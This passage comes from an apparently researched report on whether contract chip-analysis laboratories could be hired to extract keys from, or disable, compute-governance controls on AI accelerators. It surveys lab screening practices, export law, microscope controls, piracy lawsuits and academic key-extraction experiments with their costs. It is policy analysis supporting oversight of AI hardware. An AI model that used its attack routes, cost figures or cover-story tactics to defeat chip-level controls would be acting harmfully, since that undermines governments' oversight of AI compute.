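No chip laboratory in the table has published anything comparable. A smuggler who filled in the form would have to lie in writing about the final user or the destination. But Element asks only about the item and where it is going, and doesn't ask for the reason for the test or proof of ownership. A customer who had lawfully bought a governed chip in the United States and meant to keep it there could answer every question truthfully and then attack the chip.

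### What the silence might mean

The laboratories may publish little about screening because they do little of it. EAG accepts samples by post and payment by credit card, and MA-tek once reported roughly 4,000 jobs a month. Both facts are consistent with light screening. At MA-tek's volume, investigating every sample in detail would be expensive and would annoy honest customers who want results within a day.

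Alternatively, the laboratories may screen customers without describing the checks in public documents. A company has little reason to publish its checks, because that would help people get around them. Much of this trade also depends on conversations with customers. ユーロフィンFQL (Eurofins FQL), a Japanese company in the same group as EAG, quotes a price for circuit edit only after the customer has discussed the details with the technician. Wintech designs a separate plan for each job, based on the sample and what the customer needs. An engineer or account manager who has these conversations will often sense when a customer's story doesn't fit the chip.

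Laboratories ask for layout data for technical reasons, but the request may also work as an informal check on whether the customer has a right to work on the chip. Eurofins EAG (2020) calls the designer's files the operator's usual "road map" for circuit edit. A customer who can supply the full layout of an Nvidia processor is almost certainly Nvidia or a close partner, unless the files are stolen.

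This check would not stop an attacker who only wanted to photograph the circuit, because imaging and delayering can go ahead without layout data. A missing layout file is also weak evidence of an attack, because many laboratories take patent and reverse-engineering work. Even a small firm may offer reverse engineering alongside failure analysis and ion-beam repairs, as Microtech Labs of Plano, Texas, did in a 2019 trade directory in Electronic Device Failure Analysis.

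Even a partial layout file might seem normal to a laboratory. In a 2007 patent application, Hitesh Suri proposed that chip designers give an outside laboratory a layout file with only the minimum information it needs. The application doesn't show how many designers adopted the idea, but they have a reason to limit what they share. If laboratories are used to sparse files, an attacker could reconstruct one small region from a sacrificed chip and present it as an extract from a cautious designer.

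Subcontracting makes any informal check less reliable. EAG reserves the right to send samples to other laboratories that meet its requirements, and Wintech also subcontracts some of its work. Eurofins FQL has its circuit edits done at a partner's site, on chips no more advanced than 28 nm. The operator at the second laboratory may never speak to the original customer, and may know only that the chip came from a respectable firm.

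Both readings are probably right, but for different services. Circuit edit on an advanced chip is slow, expensive and impossible to plan without a long technical discussion, so a laboratory could hardly avoid learning a good deal about the customer. Laboratories can prepare a cross-section or take a few microscope images with very little discussion. An attacker could therefore order the early, routine steps from one laboratory without much explanation, and need a convincing story only for the last and hardest step.

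### Confidentiality and the chip's maker

Customers send laboratories unannounced chips, so they need firm promises of secrecy. The same promises could keep a chip's designer from learning that someone is attacking its product. EAG protects a customer's confidential information for five years and shares it only with staff who need it for the job. ISO 17025 also requires confidentiality. If an EAG operator realised halfway through a job that the sample was a governed chip and that the cuts led to its security block, EAG could stop work, but it might breach its contract by telling the designer.

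EAG's terms allow it to disclose information when the law requires it, but it must normally warn the customer first so that the customer can object. The terms have no exception for suspected wrongdoing. A court might well refuse to punish a laboratory for reporting a crime, but a manager who was unsure whether a crime had occurred would have good reason to say nothing.

Few records of the job might also remain. EAG keeps its reports for at least three years unless the customer requests otherwise. The customer can demand at any time that EAG return or destroy the customer's confidential information, including notes, drawings and samples. EAG may keep one copy for legal and compliance purposes, so an investigator with a court order might still find it.

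EAG warns its customers that other people may tour its laboratories and see work in progress, and customers agree that this "casual viewing" is not a breach. A chip designer on one of these tours could in principle notice its own product being analyzed for someone else.

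## What export-control law obliges the laboratories to check

Export-control law requires few checks beyond the voluntary ones in laboratories' contracts and order forms. It consists mainly of prohibitions, such as a ban on sending certain goods to certain companies, and laboratories check their customers to avoid breaking them. Most of these prohibitions depend on where a chip or information is going. Other laws mostly cover whether the customer owns the chip or intends to defeat a control inside it.

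### US rules on customers and chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to "items", which include goods, software and technical information, and they still apply after an item leaves the United States. An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan normally remains subject to them even when one Chinese company hands it to another.

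The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to US export rules without a licence. Posting a chip back to a listed customer counts as a transfer, so a laboratory that handles American chips needs to check its customers' names against the list.

Laboratories may soon have to check who owns their customers as well as checking customers' names. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). During the suspension, the restrictions apply only to listed organisations and addresses, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end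 of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. If the rule then takes effect, laboratories will have to trace their customers' ownership, which would take some work for a customer with a chain of part-owners like Sushi Testing's.

A broader rule, General Prohibition 10, applies to the chip rather than the customer. Nobody may buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item while knowing that its export broke the regulations. A laboratory that opens a smuggled chip has at least stored it. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, so a manager with good reason to be suspicious can still be liable even if nobody has confirmed the suspicion. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that, under BIS guidance from May 2025,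 a customer's unwillingness to answer questions may itself be a red flag.

BIS seems to think that this prohibition can cover laboratory work. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025) warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI chips, because their design or production had probably broken US rules. BIS also promised not to pursue anyone who obtained such a chip solely for technical analysis, "such as destructive testing", to find out what it can do. That promise would be unnecessary if the prohibition did not cover analysis. The promise applies only to Chinese chips, so a laboratory that opens a smuggled Nvidia processor cannot rely on it. Penalties for breaking the prohibition include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

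BIS has imposed explicit customer checks on other parts of the chip industry. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries and companies that package and test chips. When one of these companies handles an advanced processor from a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre product. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

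That November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. A contract laboratory is not normally any of these, but one that ships customers' chips abroad could count as an exporter. A failure-analysis company that also sells production testing might come under the packaging-and-test rules for that part of its business.

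The same rule affects laboratories in Singapore. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in mainland China, which would include Wintech Nano's Singapore laboratory. They now also need one to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule does not obviously distinguish a shipment of servers from a few failed samples sent for analysis. The sender must get the licence, but a laboratory that accepted samples knowing there was no licence could break General Prohibition 10.

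### Support by US persons

Other rules depend on who does the work. A "US person" is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under US law, or anyone inside the United States. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it stood in August 2026 in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), US persons need a licence to deliver or service foreign-made items that they know will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced Chinese factory, or to authorise such a delivery.

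The rule mainly targets chipmaking machines and the engineers who maintain them, but the "items" it covers include technical information. An American manager at Wintech might well need a licence to approve a report on trial wafers from an advanced Chinese production line if the factory uses the report to improve its process. The same manager at EAG probably would not, because the rule exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. Taiwan has long been in one of the partner groups, so the exemption probably also covers Americans at MA-tek.

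Packaging, assembly and testing do not count as production under this rule if they leave the chip's level of technology unchanged. The rule would rarely apply to an attack on a finished AI chip, because such an attack is not chipmaking.

A separate ban on support for military intelligence is more relevant. Without a licence, US persons may not perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist a Chinese military-intelligence user, and BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. The exemption for employees of American and partner-country companies does not apply to this ban. An American operator who knew a job was for Chinese military intelligence would therefore break the law by doing it at any laboratory, even if the chip had arrived lawfully and the report contained nothing that BIS controls.

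### Whether a report is controlled technology

Laboratories send information to their customers, and BIS controls some information as strictly as hardware. The relevant entry on its control list, 3E001, covers technology for the "development" or "production" of most controlled electronics, including advanced AI chips. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) contains the current heading. A general note to the list limits the entry to information "required" for development or production, which roughly means the information responsible for the performance that brings the chip under control.

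Few failure-analysis reports are likely to meet that test. A competitor could learn almost nothing about how to make a processor from a photograph of a cracked solder joint beneath it. Measurements of the films and impurities in a leading-edge transistor come closer to meeting the test, because a rival foundry could use them to adjust its own process. A complete circuit reconstructed from images of every layer is the most likely to count as controlled technology, since it describes the design itself.

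A separate entry, 3E905, covers information on how to make gate-all-around structures, which the newest transistors use. This includes "process recipes", the settings for a particular manufacturing step. A laboratory that slices such a transistor can measure its structure but usually cannot tell which settings produced it. The entry excludes layout files, so a reconstructed layout would have to come under 3E001 or another entry to be controlled.

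A report containing only an extracted secret key might fall outside both entries, because the key lets someone imitate a governed chip but doesn't help anyone design or manufacture one. Separate US controls on equipment and technology for breaking encryption might cover the extraction method. The key, which is the laboratory's most harmful result, could therefore be harder to classify than a routine study of the transistors.

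Whether US export controls apply also depends on where the information comes from. If an EAG engineer in California emails controlled technology to a customer in Shanghai, the email is an export. Showing the technology to a Chinese colleague in the California office can also count as an export under BIS's "deemed export" rules. A report that Chinese engineers write in Shanghai from their own measurements is much harder to bring under US law, although the regulations cover some foreign-made information derived from American technology.

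### Taiwan's list of restricted customers

Taiwan requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities" and keeps a list of restricted recipients. In June 2025 it added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC (mainland China's largest foundry), bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The listing matters to Taiwanese laboratories because at least one of them, Msscorps, is getting more work from Chinese chipmakers.

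Accounts of the listing differ on whether it covers services. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) summarises the official statement as requiring Taiwanese firms to get a permit before "shipping" controlled items to a listed entity. AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) likewise refers to selling goods. *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to blacklist in move targeting China* (2025), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, says that the listed firms may no longer obtain key chip technologies and services from Taiwan. The official statement, which is the better evidence, suggests that the permit is for the shipment.

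On that reading, a laboratory in Hsinchu would have to check the list before returning SMIC's wafers, but the rule would not directly forbid it to analyse them. It is less clear whether emailing the report counts as an export. Taiwan bases its commodity list on the European Union's, which includes technology as well as goods, so a sufficiently detailed report could qualify. The trade office also urged companies to exercise due diligence and assess each transaction's risk. A careful laboratory would probably ask the office before taking such a job.

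Taiwan also protects its chip industry's secrets through its National Security Act, which makes it a crime to steal "national core key technologies" for mainland China. The government's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. An engineer who copied a TSMC client's confidential results for a mainland customer could face prosecution under the act. The engineer would be in a much stronger legal position if the customer had bought a finished chip and asked what was inside it.

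### Mainland China and reverse engineering

Chinese law does not appear to restrict the analysis of a chip on the grounds that it is foreign. China's export controls mainly cover what leaves the country, and the laws that deal most directly with opening chips are fairly permissive.

China's 2001 regulations on integrated-circuit layouts give the owner of a registered layout the exclusive right to copy it and exploit it commercially. But anyone may copy a protected layout without permission or payment if they do so solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching, and may use what they learn to create an original layout. A Suzhou laboratory can therefore photograph every layer of an American processor and reconstruct the circuit, but a customer would need the owner's permission to manufacture a copy.

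Trade-secret law reaches a similar result. Under rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2020, reverse engineering is not an infringement if the product came from "public channels" and the person used technical means such as dismantling, measuring and analysing it. Anyone who first obtained the secret improperly cannot later use reverse engineering as a defence, which would rule out work based on stolen layout data. A smuggled chip is a harder case, because a customer might have bought it openly from a dealer in Shenzhen, and a Chinese court need not give weight to the fact that its export broke American law. The court might decide differently if the smuggler had also evaded Chinese customs.

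The United States and Taiwan also allow much reverse engineering. The US chip-protection act of 1984 permits copying a chip's layout to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Taiwan's layout law has a similar exception. EAG, MA-tek and Msscorps all sell patent and competitor studies, which depend on these rules.

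None of these exceptions was written with governed chips in mind. They let people learn how a chip works, but do not settle whether someone may use an extracted key to report a false location for a chip, or sell a chip with its licence check removed. Copyright rules against bypassing technical protections may apply to some attacks, but have exceptions for security and encryption research in the United States and China. A customer could also break a contract with the chip's seller, but the laboratory would not be a party to that contract and might never see it.

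Chinese rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an undisclosed security flaw in a network product to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If an AI processor counts as a network product, a Chinese laboratory that found a weakness in an Nvidia chip could tell Nvidia, but not a foreign researcher or the US government.

### Controls on the tools

Governments can also make an attack harder by restricting the machines used for it. In September 2024 BIS began to require licences to export scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips, under entry 3B903. It explained in the 2024 revisions that such a microscope "can be used to reverse engineer integrated circuits". BIS refuses licences by default for China and some other countries, and several partner governments have introduced equivalent controls.

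A microscope comes under 3B903 only if it meets every condition in the entry. It must position the sample to within 30 nanometres, use a laser to measure the sample's position, and store images of more than 200 million pixels. Neighbouring images must overlap by less than 5%. These conditions describe a machine for photographing a whole chip. At 5 nanometres per pixel, for example, an image of 200 million pixels covers a square about 70 micrometres on a side. An AI processor of 800 square millimetres would need about 160,000 such images for each layer, and small errors in position would make it hard to follow a wire from one image to the next.

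The German manufacturer Raith sells the CHIPSCANNER, a microscope for this kind of work. In *3D SEM image mosaics stitched over large areas*, Raith advertises it for recovering chip designs, finding hidden malicious circuits and proving patent claims. Raith does not say whether the microscope falls under 3B903, but its purpose closely matches the one BIS described.

At the same time, BIS restricted the matching software under entry 3D907, which covers programs that align images of successive layers and convert them into a layout file or a netlist (a list of a circuit's components and connections). An attacker without the designer's files would need such a program, so the control addresses a real bottleneck. The control may not stay effective for long, because software is easier to copy or recreate than a microscope, and image recognition has improved greatly since 2024.

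The ordinary microscopes in failure-analysis laboratories probably fall outside 3B903, since an engineer who already knows where the fault is does not need to photograph the whole chip. None of the 18 entries that the 2024 rule added to the control list is specifically for focused ion beams, transmission electron microscopes or nanoprobers, though other entries may cover some of those machines. The new controls are better suited to stopping someone from mapping an unknown chip than to stopping someone from cutting a wire whose position is already known.

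Chinese companies make at least some of the same kinds of equipment. CIQTEK, an instrument maker that grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China, sells scanning and transmission electron microscopes and focused ion beam systems, including the DB550, which combines an ion beam with an electron microscope. It says it has delivered hundreds of complete systems worldwide. CIQTEK presents its instruments mainly as tools for research in materials science, biology, geology and other fields, and gives no resolution figures or examples of work on advanced chips.

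An instrument that images a battery electrode well may still be unable to edit a 5 nm processor. Domestic machines could more easily replace foreign ones for routine cross-sections, which would free a laboratory's best imported tools for harder jobs.

### A smuggled chip in Shanghai

Suppose a trading company brings an American AI processor to a laboratory in Shanghai. BIS has never licensed that kind of processor for sale in China, but the company is not on the Entity List. It asks the laboratory to delayer the chip and photograph the circuits around its security block.

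General Prohibition 10 applies regardless of who owns the laboratory, because it attaches to the chip. The laboratory might not recognise a bare chip at first, but the markings on the package or the first few images would probably identify it. After that, the staff could hardly deny a high probability that someone had exported it illegally. Stopping work would not entirely solve the problem, because the prohibition also covers storage, which includes keeping the chip, and transfer, which includes giving it back. The laboratory would have to ask BIS, which can authorise either.

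US law is hard to enforce against a Chinese-owned laboratory, such as the former iST business that Sushi Testing bought. BIS cannot search premises in Shanghai or force a company there to pay a fine. It could put the laboratory on the Entity List, which would cut off American tools, parts and software. US law would also bar any American employees from working on the chip if they knew that the trading company was acting for military intelligence. Under Chinese law, the laboratory could probably do the analysis without asking where the chip came from.

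A Taiwanese-owned laboratory has the same duties under US and Chinese law. Taiwan's permit rules would add little while the chip stayed in Shanghai, because nothing would leave Taiwan. If the laboratory sent the chip to Hsinchu for nanoprobing, sending the remains back would be an export, and the company would have to check the item and the customer against Taiwan's lists. Moving a smuggled chip across a border would also worsen the company's position under General Prohibition 10.

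EAG's Shanghai laboratory is the closest real example of American ownership, although EAG's parent, Eurofins, is based in Luxembourg. A subsidiary incorporated in China is not a US person, but its American managers and any American parent company are. If a specialist in California advised the Shanghai laboratory on how to expose the security block, the advice could be an export of technology. BIS can also demand records from an office in California and penalise the company there, so an American owner has the strongest reason to make its staff ask questions.

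The same laboratory could face legal trouble in China for refusing the job. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies, and allows those companies to sue. If a manager wrote to the customer that US law prohibited the job, the customer might have grounds for a claim, so it would be safer to say that the laboratory was too busy.

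### Compliance and enforcement

That kind of refusal shows why outsiders can't easily tell whether laboratories comply. The laboratory would tell the customer only that its machines were booked, and would have no reason to publish anything. There would be just as little public evidence if a laboratory never asked about the chip's origin.

It is unclear whether any authority in the United States, Taiwan or mainland China has punished a failure-analysis laboratory for accepting a chip it should have refused. The US-person rule and the guidance on General Prohibition 10 mention no case against a laboratory, but BIS announces penalties separately, and a warning or an investigation that ends without a penalty may never become public.

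## Recorded cases and experiments on protected chips

There is no publicly documented case of a mainstream contract laboratory knowingly attacking the protections on a chip made by a customer's competitor, or of any laboratory opening an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI work) to defeat a control inside it. EAG, MA-tek and Msscorps open products made by their customers' competitors, but for patent and reverse-engineering studies, which are generally lawful.

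The public record consists mainly of lawsuits over pay-television cards, advertisements by small firms that recover code from locked chips, and experiments by university researchers. Most people known to have attacked a chip used their employer's or university's equipment.

### Companies with their own laboratories

The best-known commercial disputes over protected chips come from pay television. Subscribers put a smart card, which contains a security chip, into a set-top box to unlock the channels they had paid for. Extracting the code from one card could cost a broadcaster a lot of money, because pirates could use it to make many counterfeits.

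In 2002 Canal Plus Technologies, part of the French group Vivendi Universal, sued NDS, a rival supplier of card security owned by News Corp. It accused NDS of extracting the code from Canal Plus's cards and helping pirates to use it. Dawn's *Media giants fight over cable theft charges* reported that Canal Plus blamed trained technicians working long hours in its complaint. According to CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003), the main witness was Oliver Kommerling, who had set up NDS's research laboratory in Israel in 1996 and later fallen out with the company. Kommerling swore that he had taught NDS there how to extract the code. A lawyer for another hacker, whom NDS had hired, denied that the hacker had anything to do with Canal Plus's piracy problems.

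Canal Plus dropped the suit before any court decided who was right. It did so after News Corp and Telecom Italia bought Vivendi's satellite platform Telepiu, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*.

EchoStar, an American satellite broadcaster, and its security supplier NagraStar sued NDS over similar claims in 2003, and the case reached a jury in 2008. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reported testimony that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse engineered satellite-TV cards. The jury found NDS liable under the federal Communications Act and California's penal code, but not under racketeering law or the federal copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

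In 2012, the *Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California awarded the plaintiffs $1,500 in statutory damages and about $420 in other payments, and barred NDS from intercepting EchoStar's signal. But EchoStar had to pay $17.9 million towards NDS's legal fees, so the result offers little encouragement to a chip designer considering a similar suit.

NDS had a lasting interest in its rivals' cards, so a permanent laboratory was worthwhile. Working in-house also meant that no outside firm had to know what its engineers were doing. Much of what the public knows about the laboratory comes from a founder who quarrelled with the company. Other firms may have done similar work without such a quarrel, and their records would not show a contract laboratory either.

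Security companies also open chips themselves, sometimes at the maker's invitation. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller, a small processor for controlling devices. Nobody claimed the prize by the first deadline, so the company doubled it to $20,000 and then received four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*.

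IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) reports that the security firm used a focused ion beam to read protected data from a 40 nm chip released in 2024. It estimates that the attack takes one to two weeks of preparation, then one to two days per chip. *Security through Transparency*, an academic paper on a contest to attack the chip, also describes the result, along with five attacks that did not use an ion beam. IOActive notes that an attacker could rent ion-beam time at a university instead of paying several hundred thousand dollars for a machine. It considers products to be at much greater risk when many devices share one secret than when each device has its own.

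### Laboratories for hire

Makers of instruments and appliances lock their microcontrollers so that competitors cannot copy the program inside. Duo Security's *Microcontroller Firmware Recovery Using Invasive Analysis* explains that there is usually no official way to unlock such a chip without erasing it. Code extraction therefore attracts honest customers, such as a factory whose equipment supplier has gone out of business, and dishonest ones who want to clone a product.

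Small firms advertise to both groups. ReversePCB's *Firmware Extraction Cases* offers to recover the code from a microcontroller used in gas analysers. OnePCBA's *IC Unlock Service* claims the firm can unlock every model on the market. SemiResearch's *FLASHPIC II Reader*, a forum advertisement with a Lithuanian telephone number, describes the firm as a laboratory and offers recovery from nearly all microcontrollers then on sale.

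These advertisements don't prove that the firms can do what they offer, or that any of them owns an ion beam. OnePCBA's claim is especially hard to believe if it includes the security chips in bank cards, let alone AI processors. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis*, which offers delayering and electron microscopy, comes closest to describing a failure-analysis laboratory.

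Much of the trade needs no such equipment. In *Testing a Cheap STM32 RDP1 Flash Reader from Chinese Marketplace*, the blogger carlossless describes buying a device that supposedly reads locked microcontrollers and reports a market for such tools in China. OnePCBA claims that engineers often start with invasive study, which then helps them develop cheaper methods. If so, a laboratory might take part only once, before the resulting product is sold.

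Customers can also have chips opened without asking for any protected data. Dirty PCBs offers to photograph the inside of a chip within five to ten days, mainly to confirm that it is genuine. It warns that the pictures will not show individual gates (the small groups of transistors that make up a circuit) and that reverse engineering requires an expensive specialist service.

EAG, Wintech, MA-tek and Msscorps do not appear to advertise code extraction from locked chips. A few such jobs on cheap microcontrollers would add little to their revenue and might alarm their larger customers.

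Taiwanese courts have heard several trade-secret cases involving the mainstream laboratories. The most serious finding is against iST, in its dispute with the wafer-processing company Phoenix Silicon. In mid-2025 the Hsinchu District Court sentenced an iST employee to a year in prison for copying and using trade secrets without authorisation (criminal judgment, *刑事判決 110年度智訴字第1號*). The court also fined iST NT$5 million (US$160,000) because the employee had committed the offence in the course of the company's business.

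In a linked civil judgment, *刑事附帶民事訴訟判決 110年度智附民字第3號*, the Hsinchu District Court ordered iST and the employee to pay Phoenix Silicon NT$36.5 million. The fine and damages together come to less than 1% of iST's 2025 revenue. These were first-instance rulings that the parties could appeal. The offence was copying and using confidential information, not attacking a chip, but it shows that an employee of a large contract laboratory can misuse another company's secrets at work.

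MA-tek has fared worse in its disputes with Msscorps. In December 2025 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *民事判決 113年度民營上易字第1號* dismissed MA-tek's appeal in a suit it had brought in 2023. In 2024 the same court's *民事判決 111年度民營上字第4號* rejected an older claim against Msscorps, its founder and three other people. Both civil suits were disputes between laboratories over MA-tek's own secrets. After public prosecutors declined to charge one individual, the Hsinchu District Court's *刑事裁定 112年度聲自字第6號* gave MA-tek permission to prosecute that person privately, which is not a finding of guilt.

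A thief may be able to get a chip's layout from an insider, without using a laboratory. In December 2024, a court convicted a manager at a chip company of leaking design data, according to a case published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. The manager had led more than 20 engineers on the product, and the layout had taken them months.

### University experiments

University researchers typically buy a commercial chip, store their own secret in it, and try to recover the secret with a failure-analysis microscope. Most have chosen FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose owners can change the circuit by loading a design file. Manufacturers let owners encrypt that file, and the chip holds the key.

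In an early example, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a laser microscope to read secret data from a 60 nm FPGA (*No Place to Hide*, 2016). They believed they were the first to use this type of laser probing against a secure chip. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin then attacked newer chips, targeting a design file's encryption in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, 2017) and the stored key in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018).

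Later work focused on reducing the cost and skill required. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020), Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues replaced the professional microscope with cheaper equipment. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) used machine learning to interpret the images.

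| Experiment | Target | Equipment | Time or stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajik and colleagues, 2017 | 28 nm FPGA | Laser microscope | Under 10 working days | Recovered the encrypted design file |
| Lohrke and colleagues, 2018 | 20 nm FPGA | Laser microscope | 7 hours (US$2,100) to develop, then about US$75 per key | Recovered all seven test keys |
| Krachenfels and colleagues, 2020 | Microcontroller and 20 nm FPGA | Low-cost laser set-up | Equipment worth about US$100,000 | Recovered stored data and a key |
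| *Automatic Extraction of Secrets*, 2021 | Microcontroller and FPGAs, down to 20 nm | Laser microscope | US$509 to US$52,000 of microscope time | Recovered the stored secrets |

The $75 listed in the table for a key is the price of repeating an attack that specialists have already worked out, on a chip they already understand. The $2,100 covers seven hours of microscope time but not the years the researchers had spent learning the technique.

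The highest figure, $52,000, would pay for about 173 hours, or a week of continuous use. Attacking the same microcontroller cost $6,500 when the rest of its memory was blank, an eighth of the cost when that memory was filled with unrelated data. A processor in normal use would hold plenty of such data. The researchers thought a more stable microscope and unsupervised night shifts could lower the cost.

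### The price of renting a microscope

Lohrke and colleagues put the rent for their complete set-up at $300 an hour, including an operator. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) estimates $7,200 for 24 hours of work on a chip with an unknown layout, which is the same hourly rate, and *Automatic Extraction of Secrets* uses that rate again a year later. The three papers come from overlapping teams, so they are probably repeating one price from 2018, which may well have risen since. None of them gives a price quote from EAG, MA-tek or another large contract laboratory.

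The rate still seems plausible for ordinary work. Similar microscopes are common in failure-analysis laboratories, and the owner of a $1 million machine has a reason to keep it in use. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) notes that an attacker could rent the equipment, or even hire a failure analyst, for much less than the equipment costs to buy. A laboratory might refuse a job it found suspicious or charge far more for it.

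The published experiments show that an attacker has alternatives to renting a microscope, but they are not evidence that anyone has rented one to steal a secret. Krachenfels and colleagues built their set-up for about $100,000, and Lohrke and colleagues thought a slower version might cost only tens of thousands. A buyer with that much money could avoid a laboratory's questions, at least for chips as old as those in the table.

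### How the targets compare with an AI accelerator

Nvidia's recent AI processors use TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes, while the most advanced target in these experiments was a 16 nm FPGA. Academic targets have not moved steadily to smaller process nodes. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes experiments with a professional failure-analysis microscope on 28 nm FPGAs, the same generation that Tajik and colleagues attacked eight years earlier.

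Researchers disagree about how much this gap protects newer chips. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at 7 nm and below, individual gates become very difficult to distinguish with light, even with the best lenses. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* responds to this kind of argument by noting that an attacker, unlike an engineer looking for a defect, does not always need to isolate a single transistor.

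Whether the attack works on newer chips probably depends more on the part of the chip that holds the secret than on the name of the manufacturing process. On the 20 nm FPGA, Lohrke and colleagues found that each memory cell in the key store was about 3 micrometres across, roughly ten times wider than they had expected. They suggested that the designers had chosen large cells for reliability and long battery life. They calculated that the attack might work down to 5 nm with a better lens if key stores kept the same proportions. They warned that newer transistor shapes could behave differently, so the calculation still needs to be tested.

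An AI accelerator may not have that kind of key store. The FPGA kept its key in battery-powered memory, whereas Nvidia permanently sets an H100's identity key at the factory. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets* states that its method cannot extract a key that the attacker cannot change on a practice chip, though it may obtain other keys that the permanent key protects. IOActive did read permanent memory on a 40 nm chip, but had not tried chips made with other manufacturing processes.

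Among the recorded cases, the 16 nm FPGA that Deric, Mitard and colleagues examined in *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) has the packaging most like an AI accelerator's. Its three chips sit side by side on a silicon interposer, much like an accelerator's processor and memory stacks. With a laser microscope, the team could observe signals passing between the chips more easily than signals inside them, because larger transistors drive the longer wires between chips. Modern packaging can therefore make some information easier to reach, even though it makes ordinary failure analysis harder.

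But Deric and colleagues had help that an attacker on an AI accelerator would lack. They could load marker circuits into the FPGA and use the manufacturer's design software to locate circuits on the chip. They argue that similar steps would work on a chip with a fixed circuit, but they did not test this. Heat would also be a bigger problem on an AI accelerator. Their FPGA idled at 65 to 75°C without its heat sink, and an H100 can use 700 watts under load.

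Ruined samples would also cost more with AI processors than with microcontrollers. IOActive says an attacker would probably buy several chips in case one broke, which is easy when a microcontroller sells for about a dollar. At $30,000 each, ten spare AI processors would cost $300,000, far more than the microscope time in any of these experiments.

The test chips had the protections of ordinary commercial products, such as encryption and checks on the software loaded at startup. CNAS also has a modest view of the protections in existing commercial products, so the experiments are a reasonable guide to how a chip might fare if its maker had not planned for a laboratory attack. Deric and colleagues tested sensors designed to detect tiny changes in a circuit's timing. Even at full power, their laser changed the timing by less than a trillionth of a second, too little for the sensors to give adequate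 protection. Nobody has published a comparable test of a design like Petrie's off-switch, which has thousands of security blocks across the chip.

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) finds that most, if not all, published physical attacks on language-model systems involved ordinary processors rather than packages containing several chips. Its view that attacks on the newer packages are equally realistic is a forecast.

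The experiments are most relevant to one-time extraction, because the researchers wanted to read a secret and usually needed only a few chips. They provide much less evidence about per-chip modification. IOActive suggested that circuit edit might extend its attack on the RP2350 but had not tried it, and none of the university teams aimed to remove a control permanently and return the chip to normal use.

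## Whether a contract laboratory could be hired to attack a governed chip

Someone could hire a contract laboratory to attack a governed chip only if four conditions held. The laboratory must have the right tools. It must know the chip's design well enough or be able to learn it. Its staff must either agree to the attack or fail to notice that they are carrying one out. The result must work on enough chips to be worth the cost.

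Researchers have published several analyses of the threats to governed chips, mostly assuming that attackers have their own engineers and equipment. None of the main analyses appears to cover an attacker who hires a contract laboratory.

### Who the attackers are in published threat analyses

Most chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that the owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, and has physical access to it. They sort attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught. These range from attackers who would spend little and fear discovery to those who would spend heavily and not care about being discovered. Attackers in between, who would spend heavily but want to stay hidden, have the most use for a contract laboratory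 and a cover story.

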